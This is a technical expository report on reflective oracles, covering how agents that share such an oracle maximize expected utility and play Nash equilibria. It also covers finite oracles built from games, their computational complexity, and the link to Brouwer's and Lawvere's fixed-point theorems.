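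and returns 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The agent A puts the query (E, 1/2) to the oracle, and the oracle's answer is its action.

The difference in utility lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result gives a probability. Suppose that $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 0.75. The coin then comes up heads with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle answers 0, and the agent gets $20.

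### Why the action maximizes expected utility

Fallenstein and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 is as follows:

*The oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2) if and only if A is certain to return an action that maximizes expected utility.*

To prove it, we average the coin's odds over all the ways the simulations can turn out, which gives

P(E = 1) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

P(E = 1) is above 1/2 exactly when U(1) > U(0), and below 1/2 exactly when U(1) < U(0). The reflection conditions require the oracle to answer 1 when P(E = 1) is above 1/2 and 0 when it is below. Since the oracle's answer is the agent's action, A must return 1 when action 1 is better and 0 when action 0 is better. If the two actions are equally good, P(E = 1) = 1/2 and the oracle may randomise.

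The coin's bias must depend on how much the utilities differ, not just on which action did better. Suppose action 0 always yields utility 0.5, and action 1 yields 0.6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Action 1 does better in 60% of the simulations, but its expected utility is only 0.36. A machine that returned 1 whenever action 1 did better would return 1 with probability 0.6, so the agent would choose action 1, even though its expected utility is lower. E returns 1 with probability (0.36 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.43, so the agent chooses action 0 (worked here).

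The theorem assumes that W_A(0) and W_A(1) halt with probability 1. E runs other agents of the same type, but they don't prevent halting, because each makes one call to the oracle and stops. Each agent queries the oracle about its own version of E without running that version.

An agent with m > 2 actions can compare action 1 with action 0, then action 2 with the winner, and so on, each time asking the oracle about a machine built like E. This takes m − 1 calls. If the oracle is reflective on all the queries the agent might make, the winner at each stage is at least as good as every earlier action, so the last winner maximizes expected utility.

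Fallenstein and colleagues write that the extra actions don't substantially change the analysis, but the "if" half of the theorem no longer holds, because an agent can be certain to maximize expected utility even when the oracle isn't reflective on all the agent's queries. In an example worked out for this report, actions 0, 1 and 2 have expected utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the oracle wrongly favours action 0 over action 1. The agent then compares action 0 with action 2 and still chooses action 2, which is the best choice.

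### Many agents in one world program

Now let the environment contain n agents, each with two actions. A machine F takes one action from each agent and returns the outcome. The world program runs all the agents and passes their actions to F. Agent i has a utility function uᵢ and a model Wᵢ(b), which runs the other agents and passes their actions to F, with b as agent i's action. We build Eᵢ and Aᵢ from uᵢ and Wᵢ as before, so Aᵢ returns the oracle's answer to (Eᵢ, 1/2).

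These definitions are circular. With two agents, the program of E₁ includes A₂, which includes a description of E₂, which includes A₁, which includes a description of E₁. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

The agents and F together define an ordinary game. If the players choose the actions b₁, …, bₙ, the payoff of player i is the expected value of uᵢ for the outcome F(b₁, …, bₙ). Let sᵢ be the probability that Aᵢ returns 1. Since Aᵢ returns the oracle's answer unchanged, sᵢ = a(Eᵢ, 1/2), so the players' mixed strategies are entries in the oracle's answer table. Fallenstein and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 is as follows:

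*The probabilities s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).*

For the proof, consider one player i. In the simulation Wᵢ(b), every other agent j calls the oracle and independently plays 1 with probability sⱼ. The expected utility of Wᵢ(b) is therefore player i's expected payoff for playing b against the others' mixed strategies. By Theorem 3.1, the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) exactly when Aᵢ returns only actions that maximize this payoff, that is, when player i's mixed strategy is a best response. So the oracle is reflective on all n queries exactly when every player's strategy is a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

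### Why the calls must be independent

The proof uses independence when it treats the simulated opponents as players with separate mixed strategies. With three players, the probability that players 2 and 3 both play 1 must be s₂s₃. Game theorists multiply probabilities in the same way to calculate expected payoffs from mixed strategies.

The *MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop at which Jessica Taylor and five other participants considered oracles with correlated answers. They replaced the answer table with a probability distribution over deterministic oracles, so all the machines consult the same randomly drawn oracle. They found that the agents then play what the report calls a "joint Nash equilibrium". Each action a player might take is a best response to the joint distribution of the other players' actions, which may be correlated with one another. The player ignores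 any correlation between its own action and theirs.

Correlation between the oracle's answers can change the result of Matching Pennies. Suppose that with probability 1/2 we draw an oracle that answers 1 to both players' queries, and otherwise we draw one that answers 0 to both. Each player then chooses heads half the time, so neither action looks better to either player. But their choices always match, so the first player wins every round. If the second player could treat its own choice as evidence, it would infer that the first player had chosen the same side, and it would want to switch. When calls to the oracle are independent, the second player can't infer the first player's choice from its own.

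With three players, the individual probabilities need not even form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose players 2 and 3 are indifferent between their actions and each plays 1 with probability 1/2. Player 1 gets 0.6 for action 0, and for action 1 gets 1 if players 2 and 3 match and nothing otherwise. If their actions are independent, they match half the time, so player 1 should choose action 0. If they always match, player 1 chooses action 1 instead, which is not a best response to two independent coin tosses. (Both examples are worked here.)

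### Three games

For two players, let x = a(E₁, 1/2) and y = a(E₂, 1/2) be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play action 1. The payoffs of each game determine how often E₁ and E₂ return 1, and the reflection conditions determine x and y. The calculations below were done for this report.

| Game | P(E₁ = 1) | P(E₂ = 1) | Equilibria (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | y | 1 − x | (1/2, 1/2) |
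| Matching Pennies with a smaller prize for matching on 0 | (3y + 1)/4 | 1 − x | (1/2, 1/3) |
| Pure coordination | y | x | (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1) |

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let the winner's payoff be 1. Player 1 wins with probability y by playing heads and 1 − y by playing tails, so

P(E₁ = 1) = (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.

Similarly, P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − x. These are the same probabilities as for the machines M and N, which play the game by querying the oracle about each other, so the only consistent answers are again x = y = 1/2.

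The variant reduces player 1's payoff to 1/2 when both play 0. Player 1 still gets 1 when both play 1 and nothing when they differ, and player 2 still gets 1 when they differ. If player 2 plays 1 with probability y, player 1 expects y from action 1 and (1 − y)/2 from action 0. This gives P(E₁ = 1) = (3y + 1)/4, which equals 1/2 when y = 1/3.

If y were above 1/3, the oracle would have to answer 1 about E₁, so x would be 1. Then E₂ would never return 1, and y would have to be 0. If y were below 1/3, x would have to be 0, E₂ would always return 1, and y would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so y = 1/3. The oracle therefore randomises its answer about E₂, which it may do only if P(E₂ = 1) = 1/2, so x = 1/2.

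The change in player 1's payoff affects only player 2's strategy, because the oracle's probabilities for each player have to make the other player indifferent and so depend on the other player's payoffs. In 600 rounds, we expect both players to choose 1 about 100 times and both to choose 0 about 200 times. Player 1's total payoff is then about 100 + 200/2 = 200, or 1/3 per round. Player 1 would expect the same payoff from always playing either action.

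In pure coordination, both players get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they differ. Each player wants to copy the other, so P(E₁ = 1) = y and P(E₂ = 1) = x. If x is above 1/2, y must be 1, so x must be 1 too. If x is below 1/2, both must be 0. If x = 1/2, the oracle randomises about E₁, which requires P(E₁ = 1) = y = 1/2.

All three solutions are reflective, but the agents do worse in the mixed one, where they fail to match half the time. Even a deterministic solution can be poor. If matching on 1 gives each player a payoff of 1 and matching on 0 gives each only 1/2, an oracle may still answer 0 to both queries, because neither agent can gain by playing 1 alone.

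### Every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle

We can also start with an equilibrium and look for an oracle that produces it. Take any game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let F return the list of actions unchanged, and let each utility function look up the corresponding payoff. Suppose s₁, …, sₙ is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Its probabilities are allowed to be irrational, because entries in an answer table can be any real numbers from 0 to 1.

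For each player i, we choose sᵢ as the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (Eᵢ, 1/2). By the second part of the existence theorem, some oracle O′ answers these n queries with the chosen probabilities and is reflective on every other query. Each Eᵢ consults the oracle only about the other players' queries, so how often Eᵢ returns 1 depends only on the probabilities we chose. Since these form an equilibrium, Theorem 4.1 implies that O′ is also reflective on the n queries, and hence on all queries.

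This proof fails if the payoffs depend on further calls to the oracle, because changing the other answers may change the game. For example, let Q be a machine that always returns 0, and suppose a single agent chooses between two actions. Action 0 has payoff 1/2. Action 1 has payoff 1 if the oracle answers 1 to (Q, 1/2), and 0 otherwise. If the oracle always gives the false answer 1, choosing action 1 is an equilibrium of the resulting one-player game. But every reflective oracle answers 0 to (Q, 1/2), so action 1 has payoff 0, the agent chooses action 0, and no reflective oracle reproduces the original equilibrium (worked here).

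### Copies and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Let action 1 be cooperation, and let y be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperation has expected utility 2y/3, and defection has y + (1 − y)/3 = 2y/3 + 1/3. Whatever y is, E returns 1 with probability 1/3, so the oracle returns 0 and both agents defect (worked here).

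Agents that consult the oracle defect in the prisoner's dilemma even if they are exact copies of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of the dilemma with psychological twins, who know that they think alike. If one twin cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. A causal decision theorist therefore recommends defection. An agent that consults the oracle reasons the same way, because it uses the same probabilities for the other player's action when it simulates cooperating and when it simulates defecting.

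Nash equilibrium thus results from both the oracle and the causal models that Fallenstein and colleagues give their agents. Participants at the Stanford workshop also tried to define equilibria for evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcome to expect given that one takes it. By their definition, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium. But in the comments under the *MIRIx Stanford report*, its author conceded that the definition was probably wrong and also abandoned a proposed replacement. *Reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with a reflective oracle can do better than Nash equilibrium.

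Copies can do worse than different agents if they share a query. Consider a game that Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, takes from Reed Richter. Both players get 10 if they both choose action 1, lose 1,000 if they both choose action 0, and get 100 if they differ. If they put the same query to the oracle, they must play 1 with the same probability z. They are indifferent when

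10z + 100(1 − z) = 100z − 1,000(1 − z),

so z = 110/119 ≈ 0.924, and each expects about 16.8. If the agents use separate queries, the oracle can also make one of them play 1 and the other play 0, and both then get 100. (This comparison is worked here.)

### Self-ratification and the exact odds

Fallenstein and colleagues relate their result to a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. A choice self-ratifies if it still maximizes causal expected utility after the agent updates on the evidence that it makes this choice. In Matching Pennies between players who can predict each other, the first player's choice of heads doesn't self-ratify, because it is evidence that the second player will play tails, but tossing a fair coin does. Fallenstein and colleagues consider the reflection conditions similar to self-ratification, but applied to all the players' mixed strategies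 together.

Harper expresses the idea as an inequality. Let U_C(D) be the causal expected utility of option D, calculated with the agent's beliefs conditional on choosing C. Then C is ratifiable if U_C(C) ≥ U_C(D) for every option D. In his main example, Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and you die if Death looks for you in the city you choose. Death is very good at predicting your choice, so once you decide on either city, the other looks safer. The only ratifiable option is the mixture that chooses each city with probability 1/2. Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixture you choose but not the outcome of your randomising device.

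Independent oracle calls give a predictor exactly this ability. Suppose Death puts the agent's own query (E, 1/2) to the oracle, and goes to Aleppo if the answer is 1 and to Damascus if it is 0. The agent chooses its destination in the same way, with a separate call. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the agent survives with probability 1 − x in Aleppo and x in Damascus. With utility 1 for survival and 0 for death,

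P(E = 1) = ((1 − x) − x + 1)/2 = 1 − x.

This is the equation for the liar machine at threshold 1/2, so x = 1/2 (worked here).

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds it strange that this kind of solution requires you to choose one particular mixture. If you adopt the equilibrium mixture, you expect the same payoff from every other mixture of the same actions, so it is only weakly self-ratifying. He suggests, without a complete theory, that the probabilities might instead describe an opponent's uncertainty. Each player could then choose a pure strategy, as long as the other assigns the right probabilities to that player's possible choices.

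An agent that consults the oracle never has to choose a mixture. At a tie, it would do equally well with any odds, and it takes the action that the oracle returns. The odds must still be exact because the other agents' queries depend on them. Suppose we replace the first player in Matching Pennies with a program that always plays heads. This program would win just as often against a fair coin. But the second player's machine E₂ simulates the program, so E₂ never returns 1 and the oracle answers 0. The second player therefore always plays tails and wins every round (worked here). This explains why the odds can't be different, but it moves Gibbard's puzzle from the player to the oracle, whose answers must have exactly the right probabilities.

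### Do players need a special status?

Fallenstein and colleagues claim to provide a foundation for classical game theory in which players aren't special. Their argument depends on how little an agent needs to know about its opponents. Agent i needs the models Wᵢ(0) and Wᵢ(1), but these don't have to indicate which parts of the environment are agents, and an opponent is just another part of the program. We list the players in Theorem 4.1 to define the game whose equilibrium they play, but the agents don't use that list.

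Gibbard reaches a similar conclusion without oracles. He argues against Edward McClennen's view that games against rational opponents call for a different kind of rationality from games against nature. Suppose smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the gene also makes people reckless about smoking. The higher the chance of smoking you give yourself, the more likely you are to have the gene. Then one probability of smoking can be weakly self-ratifying, even though you have no opponent. According to Gibbard, the difficult cases are those where an action is evidence about something it can't affect, whether or not that is another player's choice.

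However, each agent's own output still needs special treatment in its model. Someone has to specify what would happen if that output changed, and requiring W_A to agree with W on the actual action doesn't settle this. Suppose the agent in the $20 and $15 example has a false model in which action 0 pays only $5. It then chooses action 1 and receives $15, as the model predicts. The model is correct about the action taken, but the agent's false belief about action 0 leaves it with $5 less than it could have received (worked here).

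A more serious objection is that the shared oracle has already selected the equilibrium before the agents choose. Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. In a pure coordination game, for instance, the agents don't need to reason or communicate to reach a common action. Suppose instead that each player had its own oracle, with player 1's answering 1 to both queries and player 2's answering 0 to both. Each oracle would be reflective on these queries if both players used it. But player 1 would always play 1 and player 2 would always play 0, so they would never match (worked here). The shared oracle therefore replaces an assumption that the players have consistent beliefs about which equilibrium they are in.

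One can reply that Fallenstein and colleagues set out to remove the special treatment of players, not to explain how players reach an equilibrium, which the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't explain either. They also don't reserve the oracle for agents, since the laws of physics in the simulated environment can depend on it too. This reply works if we accept the oracle as part of the idealised world, but it doesn't help explain how agents without a common oracle would come to hold the right beliefs.

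A lone agent can face the same problem if something in its environment predicts it. In an example Harper takes from Brian Skyrms, you choose one of three shells and keep the money under it. If the predictor expects you to choose shell 1, it puts 10 cents under shell 1 and nothing under the others. If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 under shell 2 and $100 under shell 3. If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 under shell 3 and $200 under shell 2.

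Suppose the predictor runs a separate copy of the agent to predict its choice, and the agent's utility is proportional to money. With one reflective oracle, both copies choose shell 1, and the agent gets 10 cents. With another, each copy chooses shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. Shell 2 then has an expected value of (2/3)·10 + (1/3)·200 ≈ 73 dollars, and shell 3 has the same. So the choice of oracle can cost the agent about $73 in expectation, even though the agent has no opponent with goals of its own (calculated for this report).

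## Finite oracles from Nash equilibria, and how much topology the proof needs

Agents that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for certain finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game in which every equilibrium gives oracle answers that satisfy the reflection conditions. Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, so the construction proves a finite version of the existence theorem without infinite-dimensional spaces.

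### Queries that refer only to one another

Let R be a set of n queries, (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). Fallenstein and colleagues call R closed if its machines only ever query the oracle about pairs in R, whatever answers they get. They call R bounded if there is a number B such that none of its machines ever makes more than B calls. The liar machine's query about itself is a closed and bounded set on its own, with B = 1. The machine G, which repeats a query until the answer is 1, can't belong to any bounded set. Their Theorem 5.1 is as follows:

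*For any finite, closed and bounded set R of n queries, there is a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, such that in every Nash equilibrium the first n players' probabilities of playing 1 are the answers of an oracle that is reflective on R.*

This oracle answers 0 to every query outside R, which doesn't affect the machines in R because they never ask.

Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the ith query. Because each machine makes at most B calls, P(Mᵢ = 1) is a polynomial gᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) with no exponent above B. The game has one main player for each query, and the ith main player plays 1 with probability xᵢ. This player's payoff is pᵢ for action 0 and has expected value gᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) for action 1. The player's best responses are therefore exactly the answers that the reflection conditions allow.

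The main players alone can't always produce this expected payoff. Players randomise independently, so the expected payoff of an action is a sum of products, each containing any other player's probability at most once. It can't contain x₁², and it can't depend on the player's own probability, because the action is already fixed. The required payoff can do both, because machines can make the same query twice and can query the oracle about themselves.

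Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give each main player B copy players, who play 1 with the same probability but randomise independently. For a term such as c·x₁²x₂, the main player receives c if two copies of player 1 and one copy of player 2 all play 1, and nothing otherwise, so the expected value is c·x₁²x₂.

Each copy also has an auxiliary player, whose only purpose is to keep the copy's probability equal to the original's. The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player and 0 if it doesn't. The auxiliary player gets 1 if it matches the main player while the copy does not, and 0 otherwise. Let the main player, the copy and the auxiliary player play 1 with probabilities s, c and h. The auxiliary player expects s(1 − c) from action 1 and (1 − s)c from action 0, and the difference is

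s(1 − c) − (1 − s)c = s − c.

If c were below s, the auxiliary player would play 1, so the copy would also play 1 to match it, and c would be 1, which is not below s. If c were above s, both would play 0, and c would be 0, which is not above s. So c = s. (Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in three cases, but the subtraction covers them all.)

There are n main players, nB copies and nB auxiliary players, for a total of n(2B + 1) players. Some sets of queries need fewer. The machines M and N, which play Matching Pennies by querying the oracle about each other, have n = 2 and B = 1, so the theorem gives six players. Two are enough, because each machine makes only one query, which is about the other machine.

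### The liar machine as a three-player game

For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, the polynomial is 1 − x. The main player gets 1/2 for action 0. For action 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0 and nothing if the copy plays 1. The full game, worked out here, is as follows:

| Main | Copy | Auxiliary | Payoffs (main, copy, auxiliary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
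| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

In equilibrium, the copy plays 1 with the main player's probability s. If s were above 1/2, action 1 would give the main player less than 1/2, so s would have to be 0. If s were below 1/2, action 1 would give more than 1/2, so s would have to be 1. Hence s = c = 1/2. The copy randomises only if it is indifferent, so h = 1/2 too. The main player's probability matches the fair coin that the oracle has to use for this machine.

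The two-call machine has B = 2, so its game has five players. The machine's polynomial is (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². For action 1, the main player gets 1 if the first copy plays 0, −1 if the first copy plays 1 and the second plays 0, and 0 if both play 1. The machine never returns −1, but the payoffs only have to match the polynomial on average. All the payoffs are rational, but in the only equilibrium the main player and both copies play 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, which is irrational.

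### What finite oracles cost

Fallenstein and colleagues describe the game as a constructive way to find oracles, since one can apply any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria. But writing down the payoffs requires the coefficients of the polynomials. If every machine stops after a fixed number of steps, one can list all its runs, and the coefficients are rational. A bounded set limits only the number of oracle calls, so a machine may still flip coins indefinitely and return 1 with a probability such as π/4. One can then only approximate the coefficients.

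The game can also be enormous. Ten queries with three calls each give 70 players and 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, combinations of actions. It is easier to skip the game and look for a fixed point of the function F that replaces each xᵢ by

Fᵢ(x) = min(1, max(0, xᵢ + gᵢ(x) − pᵢ)).

F raises an answer probability if the machine returns 1 more often than the threshold and lowers it if less often, but keeps it between 0 and 1. If F leaves xᵢ unchanged, then either gᵢ(x) = pᵢ, or gᵢ(x) > pᵢ and xᵢ = 1, or gᵢ(x) < pᵢ and xᵢ = 0. So the fixed points of F are exactly the answers that are reflective on R. For the agreeing machine, F(x) is 2x − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, and its fixed points are the familiar solutions 0, 1/2 and 1. Since F is continuous, Brouwer's theorem is enough to show that a finite oracle exists. (The function F is worked here.)

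Finding fixed points of functions like F is a standard problem in complexity theory. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) describes the class FIXP, which contains the problems that reduce to finding a Brouwer fixed point of a function built from rational constants, addition, multiplication and maximum. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class and showed that finding a Nash equilibrium in games with three or more players is FIXP-complete, so every problem in FIXP reduces to it. If the polynomials have short formulas, finding a finite oracle is also in FIXP.

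It is also at least as hard as finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game. Three agents that consult a reflective oracle play such an equilibrium, even if they have many actions and compare them one after another. One can calculate the equilibrium from the oracle's exact answers to their queries with a modest number of additions and multiplications (worked here).

A Turing machine can't print an irrational number in full, so an algorithm for finite oracles has to approximate some answers. Nash pointed out that a three-player game may have only irrational equilibria, according to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020). A two-player game always has a rational equilibrium, and finding one is complete for the class PPAD. A parity argument like the one in Sperner's lemma guarantees that problems in PPAD have solutions, but no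 one knows a fast algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. *PPAD (complexity)* credits Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou with the first completeness result for equilibria, which covered games with three or more players. With that many players, the result has to concern approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

An approximate equilibrium or oracle may be far from every exact one. Suppose a machine behaves like the liar machine with probability 0.02 and otherwise flips a fair coin. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 0.49 + 0.02(1 − x). The only exact answer at threshold 1/2 is x = 1/2. But if the oracle always answers 0, the machine returns 1 with probability 0.51, so the answer is wrong by a margin of only 0.01 (worked here). An algorithm that tolerates errors of this size could return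 any x from 0 to 1. Finding a point close to an exact fixed point is a separate problem. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) calls the class for such problems FIXPₐ.

The set of queries may also be very large even if each query is short. The online post *resource limited reflective oracles* considers oracles that are correct about all machines that stop within a time limit. A single call to such an oracle can replace an exhaustive search. Suppose a machine flips 20 fair coins, reads the results as a candidate solution to a puzzle, and returns 1 if the solution is correct. If the puzzle has a solution, the machine returns 1 with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, so the oracle's answer at threshold 2⁻²¹ shows whether any of the 2²⁰ candidates works. One call can settle any problem in NP the same way, so computing the oracle's answers must be at least as hard as solving those problems.

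The time limit has to cover whole chains of queries. If each query could set its own limit, a machine could simulate a program for n steps and, if the program was still running, query the oracle about what the same machine does with a limit of 2ⁿ. A chain of such queries would reveal the output of any program that halts. The post therefore does not let machines raise the limit when they query the oracle.

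The author describes the results as very preliminary, and a commenter objected that the existence proof for these oracles isn't rigorous. Theorem 5.1 fills this gap for a fixed limit of C steps. Each query short enough to write down in C steps is treated as a question about its machine cut off after C steps. The set of these queries is finite, closed and bounded (worked here).

### Replacing the infinite-dimensional theorem

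The 2015 proof treats all queries at once, but the finite theorem and the compactness of the space of answer tables are together enough. We work out the argument here in four steps.

1. List all queries as (M₁, p₁), (M₂, p₂) and so on. For each k, keep the first k queries and cut their machines off after k steps. A machine that hasn't returned 1 by then returns 0. Calls about the first k queries refer to the cut-off machines, and calls about later queries get the answer 0.
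2. These k queries form a finite, closed set, and no machine makes more than k calls. By Theorem 5.1 and Nash's theorem, there are k answer probabilities that satisfy the reflection conditions for the cut-off machines. Fill the rest of the table with 0s, and call the result aₖ.
3. By the diagonal argument, some subsequence of the tables aₖ converges, entry by entry, to a table a.
4. The table a describes a reflective oracle.

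To prove the last step, suppose that P(M = 1) > p when M runs with a. By the same argument as for the correspondence that uses answer tables alone, there is a number T such that M returns 1 within T steps with probability above p when it runs with any table close enough to a. These tables include aₖ for all large enough k in the subsequence. Once k is also at least T and (M, p) is among the first k queries, the cut-off version of M returns 1 with probability above p when it runs with aₖ, so aₖ(M, p) = 1. Hence the limit a(M, p) is 1.

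If instead P(M = 0) > 1 − p, the same reasoning shows that for large k the cut-off machine returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. It then returns 1 with probability below p, so aₖ(M, p) = 0 and the limit is also 0, as required. A tie needs no check. The argument works because any strict inequality that holds in the limit already holds after finitely many steps.

If we choose the subsequence so that the cut-off machines' probabilities of returning 1 also converge, the oracle has a single threshold for each machine. If the limit for M is above p, the probabilities for M's cut-off versions are above p from some k onwards, so the oracle's answer is 1. Similarly, the answer is 0 if the limit is below p.

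The machine K calls the oracle about itself until the answer is 0. If we stop K after c calls, it returns 1 with probability 1 − xᶜ, where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1 on each call. The only consistent value is x = 2^(−1/c), which is about 0.933 for 10 calls, 0.993 for 100 and 0.9993 for 1,000. As c grows, x approaches 1, its value in the 2015 construction. The stopped versions of K all return 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so K's cutoff in the limit is 1/2.

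Wyeth and colleagues also build an oracle from finite tables. Each table assigns a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ to each of the first k queries, and one can check in finite time whether it approximately meets the conditions. But they show that such tables exist by approximating a reflective oracle, so they first need a theorem that a reflective oracle exists. The proof in this section uses Nash's theorem to get the finite tables instead.

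We can also do without set-valued maps. In the 2015 correspondence, replace the rules for the answers by

a′(M, p) = min(1, max(0, a(M, p) + v(M) − p)),

keep the rules for the values, and assign the value 0 to machines that halt with an output other than 0 or 1. Each new entry now depends continuously on at most three old ones, so this is an ordinary continuous function on the space of pairs (a, v). Its fixed points satisfy the original rules, so they give reflective oracles, and the infinite-dimensional form of Brouwer's theorem provides one (worked here). Nash made a similar change in game theory in 1951, when he wrote down a continuous function whose fixed points are exactly the equilibria of a game.

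The proof still needs compactness and Brouwer's theorem in finite dimensions, and the two are closely related. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, cites Stephen Simpson's result that Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over the weak base theory RCA₀. The lemma states that every infinite tree of finite binary strings has an infinite branch, which is a form of compactness.

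### Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles

A proof that avoided Brouwer's theorem altogether would be more surprising, because the existence of reflective oracles implies that theorem. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* shows this with an argument based on Lawvere's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes the diagonal arguments of Cantor, Gödel and Turing.

In its simplest form, Lawvere's theorem concerns a list of functions. Let f assign to each element i of a set A a function f(i) from A to X, and suppose that every function from A to X appears in this way. Then every function h from X to itself has a fixed point. To prove it, let g(n) = h(f(n)(n)). Since g appears in the list, g = f(i) for some i, and therefore

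f(i)(i) = g(i) = h(f(i)(i)).

If X = {0, 1} and h swaps 0 and 1, then h has no fixed point, so no such list exists, which is Cantor's theorem. The proof also works if we restrict all the functions to a particular kind, such as continuous or computable ones, as long as g is of that kind.

In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. He thinks of X as a space of agents, each of which observes another agent and takes an action with a probability that depends continuously on what it observes. Every continuous policy belongs to some agent. If such a space exists, Brouwer's theorem in one dimension follows from Lawvere's. A commenter pointed out that these agents can't play Matching Pennies perfectly, because the best response jumps when the opponent's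 probability of heads passes 1/2.

The 2017 post on the converse Lawvere problem replaces continuous functions with functions that a machine can compute using a reflective oracle. Its list f comes from the universal procedure that always halts. A is the set of natural numbers, which index the machines, and f(i)(n) is the probability that the sampler of machine i returns 1 on input n. The list contains every function that an always-halting machine can represent in this way.

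The derivation of Brouwer's theorem takes a continuous function h from the m-dimensional cube to itself and proceeds as follows:

1. Record h in an ordinary deterministic oracle H, which answers whether h sends a given box with rational corners into a given range in a given coordinate.
2. Construct a reflective oracle for machines that can also consult H. The existence proof still works, because a call to H is just another deterministic step.
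3. Show that a machine that can compare the coordinates of a point x with rational thresholds can return 1 with probability equal to any chosen coordinate of h(x).
4. Apply Lawvere's argument, with one machine for each coordinate.

In the third step, the machine starts with the interval [0, 1] and encloses x in smaller and smaller boxes until H shows that the coordinate of h(x) lies in the lower two thirds or the upper two thirds of the interval. With probability 1/3, it stops and returns 0 in the first case or 1 in the second. With the remaining probability 2/3, it repeats the process on the smaller interval. Because the two ranges overlap, the machine never has to decide whether the coordinate lies exactly on a boundary. Overall, it returns 1 with the required probability.

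In one dimension, the result is a machine that returns 1 with probability h(x), where x is its own probability of returning 1, so x = h(x). Some functions don't need H. For example, a machine can use the sampler to draw two independent samples of its own output and return 1 only if both are 0. Then x = (1 − x)², so x = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382 (calculated for this report). The two-call machine has a different solution because it queries the oracle about a threshold instead of drawing samples.

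The post calls this derivation circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. It would be a new proof of Brouwer's theorem only if someone could prove independently that reflective oracles exist. But it does show that any existence proof that also covers machines with an oracle such as H must be strong enough to yield Brouwer's theorem. The finite step of our argument therefore needs a fixed-point theorem or something comparably strong.

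Garrabrant's topological question was still open when the post appeared. McCallum has since claimed a negative answer, at least for spaces where the space of functions has the appropriate topology. He also claims that Brouwer's theorem follows from a version of Lawvere's in which the same set of points has two different topologies. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that this version needs an extra condition, and describes McCallum's topological results without reproducing their proofs.

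The post suggests that one could make the analogy with Lawvere's theorem exact in something like an effective topos, a mathematical universe in which all functions are computable. The standard effective topos doesn't work because Brouwer's theorem fails there. Bauer and Hanson (2024) note in *The Countable Reals* that this topos contains a continuous map of the square to itself that moves every point. They construct a different topos, in which a single sequence lists all the real numbers and Brouwer's theorem follows directly from Lawvere's.

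Their construction starts from a sequence that Joseph Miller discovered. If the nth program uses this sequence to compute a number between 0 and 1, and the result doesn't depend on how the sequence's terms are written as digits, then that number is the nth term. Such a program therefore can't compute a number missing from the sequence. To prove that the sequence exists, Miller assigns to each program the smallest interval containing every result it could give when the same terms are written in different ways. He then applies a version of Kakutani's theorem for an infinite-dimensional cube, so deriving Brouwer's theorem from this construction is circular too.

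## More than two outputs, repeated games and learning

The existence proof so far covers machines that return 0 or 1. Players in most games have more than two actions, and in a game with many rounds they also receive observations and rewards. Leike and colleagues write each action as a string of bits that a machine produces one at a time, but then every algorithm has to work on single bits. Wyeth and colleagues instead extend the proof to any finite set of outputs. They then use the oracle to study long games, including ones where players have to learn each other's strategies.

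### Values in a simplex

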